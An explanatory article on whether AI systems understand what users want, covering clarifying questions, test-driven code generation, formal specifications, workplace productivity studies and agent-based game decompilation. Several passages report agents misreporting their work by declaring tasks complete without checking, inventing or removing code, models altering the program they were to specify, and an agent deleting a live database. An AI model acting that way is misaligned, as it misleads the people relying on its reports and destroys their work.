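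The researchers tested the trained model with five agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was 23.0%, slightly lower than without questions. In a separate test with one agent, success rose from about 15% to over 21% as they raised the limit on questions, then levelled off or fell when they raised it further.

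Missing information explained only a small part of the failures for at least one of the agents. That agent completed 15.4% of tasks when given only a vague request, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18% when it had the full goal from the start, so even perfect questions would have left more than four fifths of the tasks unfinished.

### Questions that change what the machine does

The answer to a question can be informative without helping a machine decide what to do. In an example from *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, whereas asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

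CLEAT, a training method, measures whether a question helps by continuing a conversation several times from the same point, with the simulated user's goal unchanged. In some continuations the agent has to ask a certain question, while in the others it carries on as usual and may still ask a question of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the two groups' average results. If the agent succeeded in 70% of the continuations with the question and 60% of those without it, the question's value would be ten percentage points.

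A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this difference. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted difference for each new request, and the agent asks that question if the prediction is above zero. Nobody has to estimate *p* and *L* separately, because the measured results already reflect both.

The measurements have to continue throughout training, because a question can become less useful as the agent improves. One request was for a program to average a column in a table, but it didn't specify which column. Before training, the agent wrote a program that always used the first column. After training, it wrote one that let the user choose the column, so there was much less need to ask which one to use.

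Huang and colleagues tested a fairly small model, with four billion parameters, on IN3, a collection of vague and clear instructions. After training with CLEAT, the model asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions. It correctly judged whether it needed to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.74% before training. It was less successful at recovering the missing details, obtaining only about 68% of them, weighted by importance.

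They also tried using information gain to choose which questions the agent should practise during training, but average scores were lower than with CLEAT's own measure in all six settings compared. Where a test didn't account for the user's time, they set no penalty for asking a question, so the results don't show whether people would have found the questions worth answering.

### Users who lose patience or change their minds

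In all these experiments, a language model or a set of prepared answers stood in for the user. A simulated user typically has a fixed, detailed goal and never gets tired of questions.

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) made their simulated users more difficult. Each question used up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal used up more. The users could also change their goals without saying so, sometimes because a question had made them reconsider. Simply allowing questions still raised success from 49.9% to 67.6% on retail tasks, where agents change customers' orders. On a shopping task, where the agent just has to find a suitable product, success rose only from 52.5% to 54.8%.

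Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater consequences of mistakes in the retail tasks. Another possible reason is that a shopping agent can show the user a product and learn from the reaction some of what it would otherwise have to ask.

They also analysed 16,596 sessions in which real people used a commercial agent. In 23.7% of the sessions on which their two judges agreed, what the user had conveyed did not fully match what the user wanted. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. This confirms that the problem is common outside the laboratory, but it does not show that asking more questions would have solved it.

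### Showing a draft instead

A person who hasn't decided what they want can't answer even a well-chosen question about it. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the first version too neutral and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind of unique tone, and the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. By comparing the drafts, the user discovers that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

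They built a simulated user that works this way. It might start knowing only that it wants a poem about an animal, and be unable to ask for a cat until the model mentions one or writes about something close enough. They then rewarded models for helping it work out its preferences. Models that mostly asked open questions did badly, while those that offered concrete options did better. This result comes partly from the simulated user's design, because it couldn't answer many of the questions.

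The experiment with real people therefore matters more. Seventy-five online workers completed writing tasks with different models, and those using the DiscoverLLM model were more satisfied and finished sooner. That model could both ask questions and show options, so the experiment supports combining the two more than showing options alone.

Showing a draft can take less of the user's time than asking a question. The user has to look at the result either way, so a draft adds time only when it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the draft is right, and *R* is the time it takes to explain what is wrong and wait for another version, showing a draft adds (1 − *p*) × *R* on average. When the machine is 50% sure and a correction takes a minute, a draft adds half a minute on average, which is less than a question that takes a minute.

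Showing the user a preview works for anything a machine can prepare without carrying out, such as an unsent email or a list of the files it would delete. It works badly when the user can't see the mistake, as when a report is well sourced but covers the wrong patients.

A draft can also stop people from thinking of anything better. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), Kim, Min and colleagues showed ten people small AI-generated applications, including one for planning an event on a budget. When asked what they would change, the ten made 332 requests, which often contradicted each other. Given the same pie chart of the budget, one person wanted to click through to more detail and another wanted a plain list. Yet several said they wouldn't normally have thought of changing something that looked finished. One said that after seeing the result, "my thinking converged on it".

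The researchers then built a system that could ask questions, offer alternatives or show a rough sketch before the finished version. Twelve people tried it, and their reactions to being asked varied more between people than between tasks. The burden of a question, *c*, may therefore depend more on who is answering than on what the machine is doing. If so, a machine would have to learn *c* for each user. A rough sketch helps by looking unfinished. One of the original ten participants said that if the system had shown him plain boxes first, he would have thought, "this is something I can change right now".

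## Can examples, tests or formal specifications pin down what the user meant?

People can often do a task they can't describe. In *programming by demonstration*, the user does the task once or twice while the software records each action. The software then tries to turn the recording into a procedure for similar cases, and the hard part is working out which cases are similar. If someone copies the price in cell B2 into an invoice, an exact replay will copy B2 whatever the next customer buys. The software has to guess whether the user meant that cell, the price beside the chosen product or the latest price in the column.

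Suppose a user has a spreadsheet column of full names and wants a column of surnames. They type "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace" and ask the software to fill in the rest. At least four rules fit that example:

| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Mary Ann Evans | Ludwig van Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | Lovelace | Turing | Evans | Beethoven |
| Second word | Lovelace | Turing | Ann | van |
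| Everything after the first space | Lovelace | Turing | Ann Evans | van Beethoven |
| Last eight characters | Lovelace | n Turing | nn Evans | eethoven |

If the user also types "Turing", that eliminates only the bottom rule. The other three give the same answer for every two-word name, so hundreds more such examples would not separate them. The row for Mary Ann Evans would, but the user has to know that this row is useful, and it may be thousands of rows down. If the user wants "Evans" for her and "van Beethoven" for the composer, none of the four rules works, because they only count words and characters, and finding where a surname begins requires knowledge about names.

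### Why demonstration did not catch on

*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) looks back on three programming-by-demonstration systems that Lau helped build. Each had to choose from infinitely many possible programs, and users would rarely give more than a handful of examples.

One of them, a text editor called SMARTedit, kept track of every rule that fitted the user's examples so far. If the user made a single mistake, or wanted something its rules couldn't express, no rule was left and the user had to start again. Users also complained that they couldn't correct a rule directly, for example by changing a font size to 12, and had to teach the system again with more examples.

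CoScripter recorded tasks on websites as a list of readable steps. If it misinterpreted one step, the rest usually went wrong too, yet it still reported that it had finished successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice. Sheepdog learned how experts repaired the network settings of Windows computers, but users could see what a learned procedure would do only by running it. System administrators worried that it might wipe a client's hard disk, and Lau points out that 99% accuracy is little reassurance when the other 1% can be destructive.

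Lau's account comes from user studies and informal feedback, so it doesn't show how much each problem mattered. But most of these complaints are about checking and correcting the system's guesses, and better guesses would make them rarer without eliminating them.

Some designers avoided guessing what the user meant. Topaz, a drawing editor from 1998, recorded the user's actions and then made the user specify in dialogue boxes which details should vary. It almost never got anything wrong, but the user had to make nearly every decision.

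Others gave their systems rules for guessing. Pavlov, a 1997 system for building interactive graphics, could learn a temperature converter from one demonstration. The user moved a Celsius slider five pixels and a Fahrenheit slider nine, and Pavlov inferred that the second should always move 9/5 as far as the first. The demonstration would fit equally well with a rule that the second slider always moves four pixels farther. Pavlov chose the right rule because its designers had assumed that such movements are usually proportional.

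The computer scientist Brad Myers built about 50 rules into Peridot, a 1987 system for designing parts of a screen. When a rule seemed to apply, Peridot prompted the user to confirm it, for example that one rectangle should be centred in another. People tended to answer yes to everything because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. Any system that relies on users to approve its interpretation has to deal with this habit.

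### Choosing between candidate programs

Instead of waiting for the user to think of a useful example, a system can look for one. TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, does this for small programs:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of *tests*, each of which pairs an input with a possible output.
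3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides them most evenly.
4. The user says whether the output in that test is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the function isn't supposed to handle such an input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict a "right" or "wrong" answer, then goes back to step 3 or stops.
6. The user receives the remaining candidates in ranked order, together with the approved tests.

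To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many candidates pass it and how many fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger. If ten candidates split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer from the user removes half of them. If they split nine and one, the score is 1/9, and the answer may remove only one. If all ten agree, the score is 0. When the candidates are equally likely to be right, this score ranks tests in the same order as information gain.

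One request was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". All three sample programs accept "aa_bb", so asking the user about that string would not distinguish them. Two of them also accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who wants exactly two sequences will say that "aa_bb_cc" should be rejected, and TiCoder can then discard both programs without showing the user any code.

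In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 15 programmers. For each of three small tasks, participants had to pick the correct program, if there was one, from a set written mostly by GPT-3.5. The full set contained one correct program and four with mistakes. Each participant used three versions of the assistant, one per task.

| What the assistant did first | Correct judgements (%) | Average time (seconds) | Reported mental load (0–100) |
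|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and showed all five programs | 40 | 328 | 45 |
| Asked whether the outputs in two tests were right | 84 | 284 | 28 |
| Asked the user to supply the outputs for two tests | 64 | 254 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. People were evidently better at recognising a correct output than at producing one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3.

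After a mistake like that, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. But in the underscore task, where both proposed outputs were wrong, all the participants who answered yes or no rejected "Hello_world" as a valid string.

Each percentage comes from about 15 judgements, and nine of the 15 participants worked or studied at universities, although Lahiri later calls them professional developers. The researchers also chose tests that were certain to expose one or two of the faulty programs. More importantly, they rewrote the underscore request to ask for "two sequences" and "a single underscore", so participants started with a clear description of somebody else's intent. The study shows that tests help people check code against a decision someone has already made, but it provides much less evidence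 about whether tests help people make that decision.

The researchers also ran TiCoder on larger collections of problems with a simulated user who always knew the right answer. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's success rate rose from 67% with no questions to 82% after one yes-or-no question, and to 84% after five.

### From tests to proofs

A test settles one case and leaves all the others open. Lahiri places tests at one end of a range of increasingly complete specifications. A function that finds the elements two lists have in common can illustrate the first three:

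- A *test* gives one input and its output. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the result is [2,3].
- A *code contract* is a condition that the program checks each time it runs, such as "everything in the result is in both lists". Postconditions in ordinary code belong here.
- A *logical contract* can make statements about every possible element, in languages such as Dafny. A program called a *verifier* then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every possible input.
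- A *domain-specific language* is a notation for one kind of task. A specification in it can be complete enough for other software to generate the program.

Tests cover a finite number of inputs. A contract that the program checks while running covers every input the program receives, but catches a fault only when it happens. A proof covers all inputs before anyone runs the program.

Lahiri's example of the last form is 3DGen, a system in which language models translate the written standards for network data into a language called 3D. Other software then turns the result into code that provably reads the data safely and correctly. The method has worked for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses. But it starts from documents that already define each part of a message, and a household that wants its heating off when nobody is home has no such document.

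### A specification that an empty list satisfies

A verifier only checks a program against a specification, so researchers need another way to judge the specification itself. Lahiri measures whether it is *sound*, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and *complete*, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, shows how to calculate both without having a program. Let *T* be a set of tests (*i*, *o*), where *o* is a correct output for the input *i*, and let *S*(*i*, *o*) mean that the specification accepts that pair. Then

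*S* is sound on *T* if *S*(*i*, *o*) holds for every test in *T*

completeness = wrong outputs that *S* rejects ÷ wrong outputs tried

To test whether a specification catches errors, software generates wrong outputs by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an element from a list. The specification "true" accepts every output, so it is sound but has a completeness of 0. The specification "false" rejects every wrong output, but it isn't sound because it rejects the correct ones too.

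GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for the common-elements function. It consists of two conditions:

∀*x* (*x* ∈ result → *x* ∈ *a* ∧ *x* ∈ *b*)

no element appears twice in the result

The first condition requires everything in the result to be in both input lists, *a* and *b*. The researchers who compiled the collection read the specification and labelled it "strong", their highest grade.

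In one test, the lists are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], and the correct result is [4,5]. The specification accepts [4,5], so it is sound on this test. It rejects [6], because 6 is in only one of the lists. But it also accepts [4] and [5], since their elements are in both lists. Lahiri's software gave the specification a completeness score of 0.6. Even an empty list satisfies both conditions, because it has no elements to violate them. A verifier would therefore approve a program that ignores its inputs and always returns an empty list.

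Replacing → with ↔ fixes the specification. The first condition then requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists, so nothing can be missing. With →, a useless program also satisfies the specification, and people who knew the notation well overlooked the error.

This was not the only mistake, although most of the labels agreed with the scores for the 64 specifications that Lahiri's software could check. Another "strong" specification was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could answer "one million" for a list of small numbers. The tests contained errors too. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a correct specification look unsound. Both measures depend on the quality of the tests, and a person has to say which outputs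 are right.

### What specifications written by models can catch

An incomplete specification can still expose a mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had two models write postconditions for programs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from large Java projects. The documentation for one program, which was meant to wrap text, gave a maximum line width. GPT-4 turned this into a check that no line is longer than the maximum. The check failed on the faulty program, which made some lines too long.

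The models' postconditions caught 64 of the 525 faults, about one in eight. This early result pools two models and two ways of prompting them, and GPT-4 with its better prompt caught 47. A postcondition counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty version of the program and passed every test on the repaired version, which a developer still looking for the fault doesn't have. With the better prompt, a single postcondition from GPT-4 was correct only 39% of the time, so a developer relying on these checks would have had to sort the real alarms from many false ones.

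Later work replaces tests with proofs where possible. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) has models write fuller contracts and uses a verifier to check whether they are sound and complete. But *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing a verifier is not enough. It examines 14,936 specifications of Java programs, all produced by six language models and two older tools and accepted by a verifier. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe.

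One accepted specification was for a program that switches letters between upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. For a lowercase letter, the specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so changing "a" to "Q" would have satisfied it. Its *precondition*, which states what inputs the program may receive, excluded "+" and "~", although the program handles both correctly. The verifier did not report that the requirement on the result was too weak or that the precondition was too strong.

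Spec-Harness measures correctness and completeness separately for the precondition and the postcondition, so its four scores show which part to change and in which direction. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications passed at least three quarters of the checks for both postcondition correctness and postcondition completeness. The older tool Houdini had the highest acceptance rate, 94% on one set of programs, because its preconditions often contradicted one another. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, no valid input could satisfy the preconditions. A claim about numbers that are both above 10 and below 5 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers.

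Misu and colleagues then let coding agents see the four scores while the agents worked. With this feedback, Codex wrote adequate specifications for 75% of one set of 120 programs, up from 60%, and for 41% of a harder set, up from 25%. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first set and from 23% to 28% on the harder one, though the second gain could be due to chance. But the agents took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long with the feedback, and Claude Code produced fewer specifications that the verifier could prove within the limit on tool calls.

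These are improvements in describing a program. But Spec-Harness gets its correct outputs by running a reference program, so its scores reflect what the user wanted only if the reference program does. If that program keeps one copy of each duplicated item and the user wanted all copies removed, a specification with four perfect scores will still describe the wrong behaviour.

### When all the candidates agree

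In *BeSpec*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to find the misreading and correct the specification before fixing any code. One of their examples is a puzzle about erasing numbers from a list. The player may erase the number in position *i* if it isn't divisible by *i* + 1, and the program has to determine whether the player can erase the whole list. The puzzle doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers move up to fill the gap after each turn.

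For the list [1,3], the answer depends on that rule. The player can erase the 1 because 1 isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too, because 3 isn't divisible by 2. If it stays in position 2, the player is stuck, because 3 is divisible by 3. The paper quotes two sample answers, "yes" for [1,2,3] and for [7,7], and both fit either reading, as the two-word names in the spreadsheet did.

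BeSpec first has a model divide the request into numbered clauses and predict things that any correct program should do, such as renumbering the list after each turn. It then runs up to 20 candidate programs and looks for behaviour that conflicts with a prediction. If a missing or unclear clause caused the conflict, the model adds or rewrites the clause and produces new candidates. In the puzzle, it adds a sentence saying that the remaining numbers move up.

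BeSpec solved an average of 70.6% of programming-contest problems with GPT-5 mini, compared with 64.6% for the best of nine other methods. With a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, it solved 44.0%, compared with 35.6%. A model acting as judge attributed only 37 of the 1,063 remaining failures across three models to a weak specification. Most of the rest came from code that didn't do what the specification required.

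These results do not show that misreadings have nearly disappeared, because a contest problem has an official answer and its author has tried to state everything the solver needs. When Xu and colleagues inspected 120 runs closely, they found that the rewriting had improved the specification in 55 but introduced a mistake in 12. In ten runs, every candidate program shared the same misreading, so comparing candidates could not reveal it. All ten errors were caught only because the problem included a sample answer that contradicted the programs.

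TiCoder has the same weakness, since a test on which every candidate agrees scores 0. Candidates can agree and still be wrong, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept choosing the same wrong meaning of "maximum" for a list of mixed types. Agreement between programs from one model shows that the model interprets the request consistently, but checking whether that interpretation is correct requires at least one answer from someone who knows what the request means.

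### Who can check the specification?

Brooks's warning about proofs still applies, because the user's intent isn't written down in a form that a verifier can read. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. The interface problem therefore differs from tasks that come with a complete check, such as proving a stated theorem, where a model can keep trying until a checker accepts the result. If the check leaves something out, a model that keeps trying may produce a program that passes the check but always returns an empty list.

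Specifications therefore help the person who made the request only if they narrow the gulf of evaluation, which they can do by being shorter and clearer than the program. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, using business questions such as what would happen to profit if marketing costs rose by 15%. The answer to each question was to be an interactive page with sliders and charts.

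When models wrote the pages directly, 17% to 45% of attempts, depending on the model, produced no working page. The working pages were a more serious problem, because 35.5% to 81.9% of them got at least one part of the question wrong. One question asked how much two kinds of advertising had to increase for sales to exceed $950,000, counting only certain weeks. GPT-5 produced a page with working sliders and a chart, but it showed maximum possible sales of $933,027, below the target. Its code left the restriction to certain weeks out of the sales forecast and tried too few combinations of spending. A version built from an explicit specification predicted sales of $1,253,612. A manager looking at GPT-5's page would have had no reason to doubt it, and might have abandoned a plan that could work.

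In the second method, the model fills in a form with entries for the goal, the limits and the part of the data to use. Fixed software then builds the page from the form. The form doesn't help the model understand the question, and only 52.42% of the forms were right at first. But a mistake in a form is much easier to find than one in hundreds of lines of code. After the researchers identified what was wrong and told the model what kind of mistake to fix, 80.42% were right.

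People still had to find the mistakes, because the models were right 64% of the time about whether a form contained an error and raised too many false alarms. Researchers found them by comparing each form with an agreed interpretation, and they already knew the notation. Gathani and colleagues don't show that a manager could do the same. The two people who wrote the agreed interpretations initially disagreed on 179 of the 405 questions. Neither of them had asked the questions, and GPT-4o had written more than half, so for many there was no original intent to consult.

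Most users can't check a specification written in formal logic, but they can judge examples of what it allows. Software can search for odd results that the specification permits, such as an empty list, and show them to the user. The user then has to judge only a few results, even though the specification covers every input. The heating controller could show the household what its rule would do on an ordinary Tuesday, during a frost, and when three phones leave but the visiting grandmother, who has no registered phone, stays behind. The household would probably notice the problem in the third case, provided the software's developers had thought to include a visitor.

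## Have language models solved the problem of understanding what users want?

In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "the hottest new programming language is English". A year later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai that his industry's job was to make computers nobody has to program. In June 2025 he told a London audience that the new programming language was called "human". By then Karpathy had coined the term *vibe coding* for describing a program to a model and accepting the code it writes while barely looking at it. In October 2026, *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) concluded that people can vibe code without knowing English, and probably in any other natural language.

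These claims are weaker than they seem, because someone who programs in English still has to decide what the program should do. Barnett (2023) made a stronger claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, writing that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "generally does what I intend rather than what I literally asked".

Understanding what users want takes at least five abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Cancel my gym membership."

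- It *parses* the sentence if it works out that the user wants to end a contract.
- It picks a sensible *default* if it ends the contract on the first date that carries no penalty.
- It *notices what is undecided* if it finds that the user belongs to two gyms and asks which one to leave.
- It *respects unstated limits* if it doesn't tell the gym that the user has broken a leg, although that would end the contract sooner.
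- It *acts on what it has understood* if its behaviour matches what it knows about the user's wishes. A model that could explain why the user would object to the lie, and told it anyway, would lack this ability rather than knowledge.

### Parsing ordinary language

The vibe-coding case study describes a teacher of six- to eleven-year-olds who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote her specification in Romanian, the model replied in Romanian, and the finished app has Romanian menus. A COBOL compiler could not have compiled any of her specification. Dijkstra expected a machine that could be programmed in ordinary language to be very difficult to make, but such machines now exist. The teacher was not a typical beginner, however, as she was experienced with AI tools and had recently finished a Google course.

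Karpathy's and Huang's slogans are most accurate about parsing, which language models have largely mastered for everyday requests. But the teacher also had to write that specification, test the app and get its bugs fixed. Even a model with perfect Romanian can't know whether a child may board the bus if the parents have signed the form but haven't paid.

### Choosing sensible defaults

Given a few sentences of instruction, coding agents now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* quotes an MIT economist who hears that developers can do in minutes what used to take a day.

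A few sentences can't specify everything that comes up in a day of programming. Suppose the model has to guess at 200 decisions that matter to the user, and its guesses are independent. To get all 200 right even half of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time. Real decisions are less independent, and tests catch some of the bad guesses, but models' success on long tasks would still be hard to explain if they guessed badly.

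The best workplace evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main version. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

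Yet the share of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. If models had regularly built the wrong thing, developers would probably have spent a growing share of their time undoing it.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for what was happening to everyone else in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of that was due to AI.

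The figure for reverts also needs care because it is a share. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times when pull requests rose by 1.8 times. More importantly, a change is reverted only after somebody has accepted it and then noticed a problem. When an agent misreads a request, the developer will usually say so and get another version before submitting anything, and the study has no record of those conversations.

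The share of the company's pull requests that at least one person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Since the company had about three times as many pull requests as before, the number that no person reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold. The share of pull requests with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

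He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but say that neither measure captures every defect or shows how hard the code will be to maintain.

Two surveys suggest why some misunderstandings might stay hidden. Of the 239 people who answered *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported an increase in pull requests that needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Programmers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they work with AI, they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They found and fixed bugs about as often as before, but someone who has lost track of the code's purpose will find it hard to notice when it runs without errors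 but does the wrong thing.

The people making the requests were also professional developers, and their agents could read the company's existing code, which contains many details that a request leaves out. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is small enough to be due to chance. Old programs tend to contain many past decisions that nobody wrote down, so what a model has learned about normal practice may be a poor guide there. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

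Models therefore choose defaults well when the user wants roughly what most people want, or when the context shows what this user wants. They do much worse otherwise, as the deep research agents did when a question about a drug no longer mentioned tonsils.

### More code than finished software

If models understand requests so well, one might expect far more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tests this with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much AI multiplied each kind of output, from the smallest unit of work to the largest.

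| What the developers produced | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The figure for commits includes agents that work alone, while the figure for releases doesn't. Eastwood points out that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

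Misunderstood requests could produce a gap like this, if developers threw away most of what the models wrote. But the gap would appear even if models understood every request perfectly. Somebody has to review the code, test the product and decide whether it is ready, and AI has not sped up that work as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how well more of one thing makes up for a lack of the other, and 0 would mean not at all. For a single stage of the work, with code and effort equally important at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

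output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21. Even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because the second term doesn't shrink.

Releases may also be a poor measure of what people get from AI. A team that publishes a new version every month can double the improvements in each one without publishing more often. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and a teacher who builds an app for her own school may never publish it anywhere.

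Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. An app can also do exactly what its maker asked for and still be something nobody else wants. Brooks would have recognised this difficulty, because he thought deciding what to build was harder than writing the code.

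### Work that comes with an answer key

AI has been especially successful at rebuilding old video games. Programmers write a game's *source code*, and a *compiler* translates it into instructions for the machine. Shops sell only those instructions. *Decompiling* a game means working back from them to source code that people can read and change. Volunteers used to spend years on a single game. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that one community of these volunteers closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work too easy.

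TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress partly to better tools and volunteers' earlier groundwork, but mainly to an automatic check. In *matching* decompilation, the agent compiles its new source code with the original compiler and compares the result with the original game, byte by byte. If they differ, it tries again, and it can do this for hours without asking a person anything. Computer-checked proofs suit AI for the same reason.

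One project worked first without such a check and then with one. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of using agents to decompile a first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware identifies it as the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, so Heumann and his collaborators thought the work was going very well.

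The code was easy to read but wrong. Agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts as unnecessary. The original read a setting directly from memory, but the agents had built a lookup table that was orders of magnitude slower. That might have been a reasonable default in a new program, but it was a bad way to reproduce an old one.

Heumann blames the team's failure to define what counted as correct when its aims conflicted. The team had asked for an accurate copy of the game, but also for bug fixes and a version that would run on modern systems. The reviewing agent had the original game to compare with, but it couldn't tell whether a difference was a mistake or an improvement. When another agent had left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead of checking the game.

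The team then postponed the improvements and set out to build an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function behaved like the original. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the game's functions now match the original byte for byte. The test may not be the only cause, since the models and the team's instructions also changed, among other things. The agents could evidently write matching code, but they had lacked a way to find out which code the team wanted.

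Source code that compiles to a byte-for-byte match with the original game can still miss part of what the user wants. Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, wants code that a developer of that period might plausibly have written (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two pieces of source code can compile to identical bytes, and so both pass the comparison, even when only one makes sense to a human reader.

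Most requests come with no correct answer to check against. If a household already had a controller that treated every guest correctly, an agent could copy its behaviour, but then the household wouldn't need a new one. Success at matching and proving shows how much a model can do after somebody has settled what counts as right, but is little evidence of whether the model could have settled that by itself.

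### Noticing gaps and respecting unstated limits

For a month, nobody in Heumann's project noticed that "correct" had not been defined. The experienced programmers and the agents both missed it, so it would be unfair to call it a weakness peculiar to language models. But the agents had more chances to notice, because they decided what to keep, function by function.

The controlled tests support the same conclusion. In AM-Bench, agents usually failed to ask about a missing goal and almost never asked about a missing constraint. The experiments with clarification requests showed that training can improve this, but for now agents are clearly weak at noticing what is undecided.

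Unstated limits are harder to judge. Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, a reference to the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill one and it floods the room. He has mostly been right. A present-day model asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building will not suggest blowing up the gas main.

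Agents do break less dramatic limits. The closest case to the broom flooding the room is the agent that deleted a company's live database during a test, although that agent may have misidentified the system it was working on, whereas the broom was too thorough. Even the best model in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's deliberately difficult tests often missed unstated conditions. Models seem to be good at ruling out actions that nearly everyone would find appalling, but much worse at respecting limits that depend on a particular workplace, such as avoiding a file that looks useful but contains passwords.

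Stating the limit helps a great deal but may not be enough over a long job. Heumann found that agents drifted from their instructions as they accumulated material. They left functions unfinished or declared work complete without checking it properly. His team wrote a document stating the goal and what to avoid, and set a timer to prompt the agents to reread it every hour.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

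A model could know everything relevant and still not act on it. That possibility is central to a dispute in AI safety over whether language models have made *alignment*, the problem of building AI that pursues what people want, easier than it once seemed. Much of the argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and his story of the Outcome Pump, which gets a mother out of a building by blowing it up.

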